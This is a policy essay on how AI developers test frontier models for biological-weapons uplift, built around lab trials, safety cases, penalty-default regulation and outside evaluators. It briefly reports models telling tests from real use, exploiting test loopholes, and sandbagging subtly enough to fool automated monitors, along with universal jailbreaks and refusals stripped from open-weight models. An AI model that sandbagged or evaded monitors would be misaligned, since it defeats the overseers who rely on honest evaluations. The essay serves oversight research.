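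Expert scores also show what counts as a low score. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38% on the institute's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A model that scored 40% in biology would have beaten the specialists, even though its score might look like a failure.

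A positive control checks whether a test works, but not how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's abilities. In one experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and software tools they gave a leading model for hacking tasks. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also let the model reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before (tokens are the units of text a model processes). A developer that tested the model without this work would have underestimated its hacking ability.

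Users keep improving the tools around a model after its release. On a public test of software engineering, the best tools built by outsiders raised the leading model's success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. New models with only basic tools still did worse than the previous generation with its best setup. A model just below a threshold on release day can therefore cross it months later without any change to its weights.

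A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had not found any model doing so unprompted.

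Finding no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is reassuring only if the detection methods work. They worked well on small models but less well on a larger model doing a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures are hard to tell from honest mistakes. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. Detectors therefore need a positive control too. Testers can tell a model to hold back on some tests and count how many of those cases the detector catches. If it catches only half, finding no sandbagging elsewhere is weak evidence that there was none.

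### What each kind of test can exclude

Developers have four main kinds of evidence about biological weapons, and each costs more than the one before it.

| Evidence | What a poor result can exclude | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | That the model has the necessary knowledge | Whether a novice could use that knowledge |
| Expert red-teaming | Useful help with the steps the experts tried | How much the model would help somebody less skilled |
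| Written-plan trials | That novices with the model can produce a workable plan | Whether they could carry the plan out |
| Laboratory trials with novices | A large gain in practical success | Whether they could obtain materials and complete a real attack |

A poor result on a cheap test can make the expensive ones unnecessary. If a model doesn't know how a procedure works, even after serious attempts to draw the knowledge out, it is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through it. If the model does well, the developer needs stronger evidence to rule the danger out, although the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

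Question-and-answer tests can still rule out dangerous capabilities in weak models, but no longer in leading ones, because leading models now outscore experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). AISI found that models first beat its biology experts in early 2024 and later exceeded their scores by as much as 60%.

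Expert red-teaming, like Deloitte's three days with Opus 4, is more flexible because the experts can follow up on whatever the model gets right. If they can't get useful help with an essential step, a novice probably can't either. But experts may dismiss as obvious advice that a novice would find valuable. They may also get good answers only because they know what to ask. Their report is a judgment without a confidence interval, and it covers only the steps they had time to try.

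In a written-plan trial, novices write a procedure with or without a model's help. When AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio can overstate the change in success rates. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the internet group's rate.

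Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar gain on other computer-based tasks. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

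The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that participants were not getting the most out of the models. Because of this elicitation gap on the user's side, even a trial with real people can underestimate what a more skilful user would achieve.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Written plans and quiz answers do not show whether somebody can keep cells alive or handle small volumes of liquid accurately. To find out, the nonprofit Active Site ran what was then the largest trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory, from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The control group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading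 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals, equipment and materials, including some irrelevant items, but no protocols. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease.

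Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But AI seemed to help with individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend.

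The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

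The trial also had no positive control, such as a third group advised by an experienced biologist. That group would have shown whether good advice could get many novices through all three tasks in eight weeks. If its completion rate had also been about 6%, the trial could not have detected even excellent help from a model. The cell-growing result suggests that the trial could detect help with that task, but it doesn't suggest the same for the whole sequence.

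A trial would be more sensitive if it had more participants or used a task that more people could finish. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a doubling of the success rate and the model has no real effect. The method used for the heart-risk margins, adjusted for success rates, gives the trial size needed for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling. If 6.6% of the control group could finish the task, the trial would need about 82 people to finish, which means recruiting more than 1,200 participants. If 30% could finish, about 200 participants would be enough, but the easier task would reveal less about the steps that stop most novices.

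### Whether it excluded a worrying uplift

Hong and colleagues estimated how many times more likely people with AI were to succeed. After seeing the results, they also fitted a statistical model that combined information from all the tasks.

| Estimate | Success with AI divided by success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
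| A typical task of this kind, statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

These intervals exclude a fivefold uplift but not a doubling, so whether they rule out a worrying uplift depends on where the limit is set. All three end just below 2.8 times, which Anthropic had treated as the acceptable limit in its planning trial of Opus 4. But that limit applied to scores for written plans, and nobody had shown that it was right for laboratory work.

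One way to connect laboratory success with danger is to survey forecasters and experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when respondents imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without it.

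The top of the observed interval corresponds to a completion rate of about 17% with AI. If the forecast risk rises linearly between completion rates of 5% and 25%, a rate of 17% adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an outbreak. If such an outbreak caused a $1 trillion loss, the expected cost would be about $2 billion a year. The forecasts are opinions about an event with no good statistics, and the middle half of them ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Still, the trial could not exclude an uplift serious enough to justify substantial safeguards.

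The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. The median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, but only 5.2% did. Parry and colleagues report that after respondents learned the results, their median forecast of the chance of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial is less informative about an unusually able or determined attacker, because it measured the average effect on paid volunteers who could not study outside the sessions. Attackers could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. But they would have to obtain their own materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship of this kind for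 growing cells. Neither result settles whether heavier use helps, because harder-working participants might also have asked more questions.

### Results for models that have already been replaced

For most of the trial, participants used models released by June 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The paper appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic was already reporting on Opus 4.6.

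A trial like this takes too long to fit into an ordinary release schedule. One of its designers explains in an essay for METR that four people worked on it for over a year, while companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, which a large AI company can afford. The main constraint is a shortage of people who can run such studies.

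The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what scores on quicker tests mean in practice. In 2025, for example, models that outscored most virologists on written tests still gave novices little measurable help in completing the full set of laboratory tasks. A developer could use that finding to interpret a new model's scores if the new model was not much better. The proposal also depends on companies being able to tighten safeguards after a release if a later trial shows greater risk than expected, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights.

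New models may not have the limitation that held back the old ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The analysis concentrated on DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock before doing any practical work.

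The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models explained part of the failure, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. They caution that people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the practical stage anyway. Even so, the trial's result is weak evidence that a late-2026 model is safe, because models newer than those tested have improved at a step that stopped many participants.

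### The structure of an inability case

No single test can show that a model can't help someone make a weapon, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a cannot-rule-out trigger does.

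In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even without special safeguards. The main claim might be that a novice with the model is not significantly more likely to succeed in making a biological weapon than one without it. That claim would depend on five narrower claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the realistic routes to a weapon | Threat models reviewed by outside experts | A route that nobody considered |
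| On every route, the model gives too little help with at least one step that novices cannot manage | Tests with positive controls, trials with people | Scores at expert level, or help with that step from another source |
| Testers got as much from the model as an attacker could | Tests without refusals, a record of elicitation work | An outsider who gets much better results |
| The model did not hold back | Detectors that testers have tried on known cases | A detector that misses many of those cases |
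| The model will stay below the threshold until the next assessment | A forecast of improvements, with a margin for error | New tools that raise its ability faster than expected |

The main claim fails if any of the five sub-claims is wrong. A reader who is 90% confident in each, and considers them independent, should be only 59% confident that all five are true. Laying out the argument this way shows which sub-claim most needs more evidence.

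The developer also has to say how much risk is acceptable. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in 10 million. Nobody could show that the risk is this low by counting years without a disaster. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that a company or regulator first set the acceptable risk, then model the ways the harm could occur, and use these models to choose the capability at which the risk would become too high. Testers can then measure that capability.

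Experts still have to judge how the capability relates to the risk, so Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. Setting the limit before testing at least stops a developer from choosing it to fit the results. The FDA likewise set its heart-risk margins before companies ran their trials.

For the fifth sub-claim, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training that uses more than 10% of the computing used in the model's initial training. Once the improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

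Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. An inability case is especially open to this criticism if the developer selects the tests, since a well-organised document can still omit a test that would have revealed the capability.

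### When the argument has to rest on safeguards

The second sub-claim fails first as models improve. When models scored far below experts, a developer could point to knowledge they lacked at many steps. Leading models now outperform experts on most of the quick tests, so the developer has to rely mainly on the difficulty of laboratory work, especially the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing rather than reading.

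In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that practical difficulty is a weak defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial partly supports them. Over half of the control group learned to grow human cells without AI or a teacher, which was much better than the researchers had expected. But few people completed the whole sequence, so practical difficulty still protected against most novices in 2025. Whether it protects against the ablest few, or will remain as strong when the advice improves, is much less certain.

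A developer that can no longer defend the second sub-claim must instead argue that safeguards will stop people from using the ability. It needs evidence that filters block dangerous requests, that jailbreaks are hard to find, that staff notice and fix them quickly, and that thieves cannot copy the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched to this argument when they treated models as having crossed a biology threshold.

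Tests of safeguards can also miss weaknesses. A red team may find no jailbreak because it isn't very good. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to late 2025, so a developer whose own testers find none should ask whether they would have found the ones AISI did. Safeguards had improved, however. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. This is evidence that safeguards became much harder to bypass, but it doesn't show that attackers can't bypass them.

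Developers who publish their weights cannot rely on this argument. Anyone with a copy can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot fix a weakness after release. Before release, they need a sound case that the model lacks the dangerous capability, with a larger safety margin because outsiders can keep improving the model indefinitely.

### A minimum filing

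A developer that wants to avoid safeguards by claiming that a danger is ruled out should have to file at least the following:

1. The exact danger, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and what they could do without the model. The filing should state the largest acceptable uplift and show that the developer set it before testing.
2. The version of the model tested, how it differs from the one for release, and results with refusals and filters switched off.
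3. A record of the elicitation work, including the hours spent, the tools tried and how much the scores were still rising at the end. If two more weeks of work would probably add 10 points, a score 5 points below the threshold rules out nothing.
4. An expert baseline and a positive control for each important test. If the positive control fails, the developer may not count the model's failure as evidence of safety.
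5. The results of checks for test recognition and deliberate underperformance, along with the share of known cases that the same checks caught.
6. For any model that matches experts on the quick tests, a trial with people in which the top of the 95% interval is below the acceptable uplift. If the trial used an older model, the developer must show that the new one is no better at the steps where participants failed.
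7. Every relevant result, including unfavourable ones, unfinished tests and missing answers.
8. An expiry date, a buffer for later improvements, and a list of events that would end the claim early, such as a new tool that raises the model's scores beyond the buffer.
9. A signed opinion from an outside reviewer who has seen the raw data, stating whether the evidence supports the claim.

If any item is missing or inconclusive, the safeguards should stay on. The developer of a small model could meet these requirements fairly cheaply, because a model that remains far below experts after serious elicitation would not need a trial with people. For the leading models of late 2026, developers probably cannot satisfy the sixth item in biology. These models outperform experts on many of the quick tests, and the best laboratory trial, which used models more than a year older, could not rule out a doubling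 of the success rate.

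## How the cases compare, and how such rules are gamed or become routine

A developer has little reason to assemble the evidence on that list if living with the safeguards is less of a burden. The seven cases differ widely in this respect.

| Case | Danger | Who must show what | Who judges | Default safeguard and its cost | Exit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Novices making weapons capable of mass casualties | Anthropic's staff, that the model is safely below the threshold | Two Anthropic officers | Filters and tighter security; moderate cost, mostly prepared in advance | The same showing, with no deadline | Safeguards at launch, but no biology filters on contractor platforms for 11 months |
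| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025–26 | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | OpenAI assigns no clear burden; DeepMind's staff must find that a model reached an alert threshold | The companies | Filters and restricted access; for Astra, also paused work | Further studies, at the company's discretion | OpenAI's biology rating became a default, and its cyber precaution became a finding |
| Anthropic's new policy, 2026 | AI that automates AI research | Anthropic, that a model is over the threshold | The same two officers, with outside review in some cases | A published explanation; low cost | None needed, because doubt triggers nothing | Anthropic raised the threshold; METR found its evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low |
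| Diabetes drugs, 2008–20 | Heart attacks and strokes | The maker, that the added risk is below a set margin | FDA | No sale; very high cost | A trial with enough events | Eight trials found no added risk of the listed events, and the FDA dropped the margins |
| Industrial chemicals | Harm to health or the environment | In the EU, the maker submits data; in the US, the EPA must restrict a new chemical it knows too little about | ECHA for a share of files; the EPA | In the EU, no sale without a file; in the US, limits such as gloves or production caps | A complete file, or the missing test | Many thin files in Europe, slow reviews in America |
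| Proposition 65 | Cancer or reproductive harm | The business, that exposure is below the legal limit | A court, if somebody sues | A warning label; very low cost | A published safe level, or proof in court | Labels everywhere, some safer products |
| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria spreading disease | Researchers, that lighter containment is enough | NIH | Special laboratories and weakened bacteria; high cost | Revision of the guidelines | NIH lifted most restrictions within about eight years |

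In only two of the seven cases did the rule lead people to produce evidence that did much to settle whether the danger was real. Makers of diabetes drugs ran trials large enough to detect moderate harm, and government scientists tested a worst case in mice. Both groups faced a burdensome default and had a realistic way out of it. Warning labels are cheap, and most businesses that print them have never found out whether their products are dangerous.

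The AI companies also judge their own evidence. Anthropic changed its research threshold, whereas a drug maker could not change the 1.8 margin when a trial went badly. Seven cases cannot prove that how burdensome the default was, or who judged the evidence, caused the differences between them, since drug makers also hoped to discover benefits and biologists wanted to get on with their experiments. But a legal theory predicts much of the pattern.

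### Penalty defaults

The theory comes from contract law. Courts fill gaps in contracts with default rules. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that some of these rules work because one party dislikes them. To avoid the default, that party has to negotiate a different term, which reveals what it knows. Ayres and Gertner called such a rule a penalty default.

Their main example was the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A miller sued a carrier for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court held that he could not recover them unless the carrier had known about the special circumstances. A customer who could suffer unusually large losses therefore has to tell the carrier beforehand or bear them himself. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, notes that scholars have argued since the idea was proposed about which rules, if any,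 are penalty defaults.

*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applied the idea to environmental law. A regulatory penalty default imposes a harsh requirement that a company can escape by winning approval for an acceptable alternative. Unlike the miller, who already knew how much a delay would cost him, a chemical company may not know whether its product is toxic, so the default has to be harsh enough to make the company pay for research as well as disclose what it has. Without such pressure, Wagner (2004) argues, companies with a lot at stake resist producing information that might incriminate them and spend money on discrediting public research.

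### When a firm investigates

Let B be what the safeguard costs the firm over the period for which a study could lift it, r the chance that the study will clear the product, and S the cost of the study. The study saves the firm r × B on average, so it is worth paying for only if

r × B > S.

Suppose an AI developer is considering a laboratory trial that costs $1.9 million, as the 2025 trial did, and thinks the trial has a 20% chance of clearing the model. If the safeguard is a filter that costs the developer $3 million in computing and lost customers, the trial would save $600,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer keeps the filter and skips the trial. The trial would be worthwhile only if the chance of clearing the model were above 63%. If the safeguard instead keeps a product off the market that would have earned $100 million, the trial is worth $20 million on average,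 and the developer should run it even if the chance of success is only 2%.

The length of a study also matters, because a company can lift the safeguard only for the months that remain after the study ends. If a filter costs $5 million a month and the model will be on sale for a year, a two-month trial could save up to $50 million, or $10 million on average. An eleven-month trial could save only $5 million, or $1 million on average, which is less than the trial costs. AI companies replace their models so quickly that they may not find a slow trial worth running, even when the safeguard is expensive.

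A study may also show that the product is dangerous. If the chance of that is h and the finding would cost the firm H in lawsuits, lost sales or stricter safeguards, the condition becomes

r × B > S + h × H.

Under a positive-finding trigger, the firm starts without safeguards, so B is zero and the condition can never hold. This is the "strategic ignorance" of the American chemical makers. In the delayed-product example, a 10% chance of a finding that costs $50 million would add $5 million to the right-hand side, but the trial would still be worthwhile.

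The Endangered Species Act shows what happens when the terms of this formula change. The Act forbids harming listed animals, including by damaging their habitat, so it can stop building on private land. In 1982 Congress created an exemption for landowners with an approved conservation plan, but for many years few used it. Karkkainen explains that the plans were expensive (a high S), that officials had wide discretion to refuse them (a low r), and that patchy enforcement let landowners who kept quiet ignore the ban (a low B).

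In the 1990s, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt used the listing of the California gnatcatcher to change this. The songbird lived in fast-growing parts of southern California, so the listing threatened to disrupt development there at huge cost. Landowners joined officials and conservationists in drawing up regional plans. By September 2001 there were more than 360 plans nationally, covering 30 million acres. Landowners had begun to use the exit, but the number of plans doesn't measure how the animals fared.

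Karkkainen treats Proposition 65 as the model of a penalty default, even though businesses can often comply with a cheap label. He was thinking largely of factories. A factory has to work out who breathes its emissions and warn them with signs, newspaper notices or letters, and a plaintiff can always argue that it missed somebody. That uncertain liability made B large enough to satisfy the inequality, so companies helped California set and defend safe levels for individual chemicals. The state had set nearly 300 by the time he wrote. The inequality fails for a snack maker, which can comply by printing a sentence on the bag.

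David Roe, who helped to write Proposition 65, credited it with an 85% fall in California's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. Roe had a stake in the law's success, and companies were also responding to other rules and pressures. Still, the difference is large, and the businesses involved were the kind for which the default was most costly.

Governments can also encourage studies without making the safeguard harsher. They can share the cost of proof, as California did for coffee, which lowers S, and they can state exactly what result will be enough, which raises r for safe products.

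### Five ways round the rule

A costly default also gives firms a reason to look for cheaper ways out than an honest study.

| Way round the rule | Case | Documented | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine the danger | Anthropic's automated-research threshold | Anthropic dropped the lower threshold two weeks after admitting that ruling it out was becoming difficult | That it wanted to escape the rule |
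| Test weakly | Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 | The lowest answer covered any chance below 50%, and the company questioned only staff whose answers implied more risk | That anyone designed the survey to reassure |
| File thin evidence | REACH registrations | At least 24% of the entries that auditors checked in one tonnage band fell short | That companies left out data to deceive |
| Weaken the safeguard | Security for Opus 4 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from the standard about a week before launch | That the launch prompted the change |
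| Say "precautionary" to avoid a finding | OpenAI's biology rating | Fourteen months after the first such rating, the evidence on GPT-6 Astra still supported only a precaution | That OpenAI preferred not to know |

The last column lists only suspicions. Each company had a respectable reason for what it did, and nobody has produced evidence of bad faith. But a lower standard protects people less whatever the motive, so a good rule should guard against the conduct without requiring proof of intent.

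Anthropic appears three times partly because it publishes so much. A company that makes specific promises and keeps a changelog gives critics more to find than one that promises to act "as appropriate". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%; the median was 18% and the lowest score was 8%. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them.

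Changing the definition of a danger can be legitimate. California was right to consider coffee as a whole instead of the acrylamide in it. A company could show good faith by applying both the old and new definitions for one round of assessments and publishing both results. This would take little extra work, since the evidence is mostly the same, and readers would see whether the new wording had changed the outcome. To prevent the safeguard from being weakened, a company could fix the security standard when it sets the threshold and delay any later reduction until after the next release.

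To catch weak tests and thin documentation, someone outside the company should review the evidence before the safeguards are removed. Otherwise, a company that skips a good study saves its full cost and may never be challenged over it.

The suspicion about the word "precautionary" is the weakest of the five. OpenAI could have left the question of Astra's cyber capability open, but it replaced its precautionary rating with a finding of Critical capability in 25 days. A company might well still prefer a precaution to a finding, since a finding that its product is dangerous could interest regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers. A time limit would settle such doubts. For instance, a company that had not resolved a precautionary rating within a year could have to treat it as a finding until it produced evidence to the contrary.

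### When precaution becomes routine

If every new model gets the same rating, people can no longer use the rating to tell which models are dangerous. That is a failure for a warning label, which protects people only if they learn something from it. Safeguards such as filters and locked doors still work, because they don't depend on anyone learning from them.

Laboratories handle ordinary patient specimens at biosafety level 2 without first checking whether each one is dangerous. This is an accepted use of precaution because the measures are inexpensive, most specimens are harmless, and testing a specimen to decide how to handle it would itself require handling it.

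The formula for a single firm extends to a whole class of products. Suppose that only one leading AI model in 20 could pass a $1.9 million trial. Developers would then spend $38 million on trials for every model allowed to drop its biology filter. Unless the filter costs that model's developer and users more than $38 million, it makes more sense to require it on every leading model than to decide case by case. A standing requirement also removes some opportunities for gaming, because a company gains nothing by redefining the danger or testing weakly if the filter stays on anyway.

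The money saved should go into checking the filter. Once a safeguard is routine, people tend to assume it is working, as Anthropic's staff apparently did while the filters were off on the contractor platforms. The burden a safeguard imposes can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused almost five times as many harmless biology requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, and each of those refusals counts towards C in the expected-loss rule.

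Routine use of a safeguard becomes a failure when new evidence can no longer change how the safeguard is used. A company that calls its filter a baseline should still say what evidence would lead it to narrow or remove the filter, and when it will next review the question. It also needs a separate trigger for the next level of danger, with its own tests. OpenAI has taken a step toward this by aiming its newer biology tests at more advanced abilities.

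### What the law adds

Voluntary rules leave the company free to change any part of them. Lawmakers in Europe and California have each removed some of that freedom.

The EU AI Act contains something close to a cannot-rule-out trigger. Under Article 51, general-purpose AI models with "high-impact capabilities" count as posing systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks, but if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model keeps its classification. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

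The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, and the Commission decides. A number is harder for a developer to reinterpret than a phrase like "significant help". But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, as tonnage is for chemicals. Anthropic (2026) proposes legislation that uses the same figure alongside a test of company size. Anthropic acknowledges that training a dangerous model may take less computing power over time, and suggests adding a threshold based on what models can do.

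The presumption is also unlikely to produce much evidence that models are safe. The leading developers already do much of what the Act requires, so B is small for them and a successful rebuttal would save them little. For the largest models the rule works as a baseline, and the chance to rebut it matters mainly to a company whose model took a lot of computing to train but has narrow abilities.

California took a different approach in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Large developers must publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The law is also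 meant to produce evidence for later policies. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

SB 53 can make a company's cannot-rule-out trigger enforceable, but only if the company has written one into its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with the law, says OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when "we are unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". That sentence describes past practice, as an example of OpenAI's safety margins, and does not promise that the company will do the same next time. If OpenAI released a model with lighter safeguards while the evidence was inconclusive, California would struggle to use that sentence to show a violation.

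Because the law holds companies to their own words, it gives their lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will", since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

The fine is also small. Under the formula used for REACH, a single $1 million fine would deter a company from skipping a promised $1.9 million trial only if the company had more than about a two-in-three chance of being caught. Reputation may deter companies more than the fine does. Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is a first step and that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

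### Assessors inside the companies

Most outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this is too late. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a failure of this kind.

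In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to admit independent evaluators and give them access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

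Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

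Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. The terms usefully allow Apollo to publish the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether the assessors found no problem or had no chance to look. A positive control serves the same purpose in an experiment.

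Embedded assessors can make weak testing and missing safeguards harder to hide. They have less effect on the burden of proof, because they investigate and report but the company still decides. OpenAI also chose its own assessors, and companies might learn to choose lenient ones. Anthropic's legislative proposal calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

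Anthropic's experience shows how much can depend on the trigger. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company agreed in October to outside assessment by METR, which published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Under Anthropic's July policy, one condition for automated research is that progress be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Unless METR's estimate was very precise, it could not rule out that Anthropic had met this condition. The condition would then count as met under a cannot-rule-out trigger, but under the July policy it counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

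### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law covering all the leading developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the pace of the most advanced development. He rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

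The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply whether or not anyone thought the model dangerous, so a company could not avoid it with weak tests or a convenient definition of the danger. It gives people time to look for problems, but it ends on a fixed date even if the developer has not ruled out any danger by then.

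Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. If a company had a new model ready for internal use every 120 days, a 14-day wait would remove 12% of the time in which each model could help build the next, and a 90-day wait would remove 75%. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait. The Straits Times saw the gap between the recommendation and the practice as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

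Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to a cannot-rule-out trigger. The company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by then. Anthropic will decide for itself whether the work is satisfactory. It reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues during the delay.

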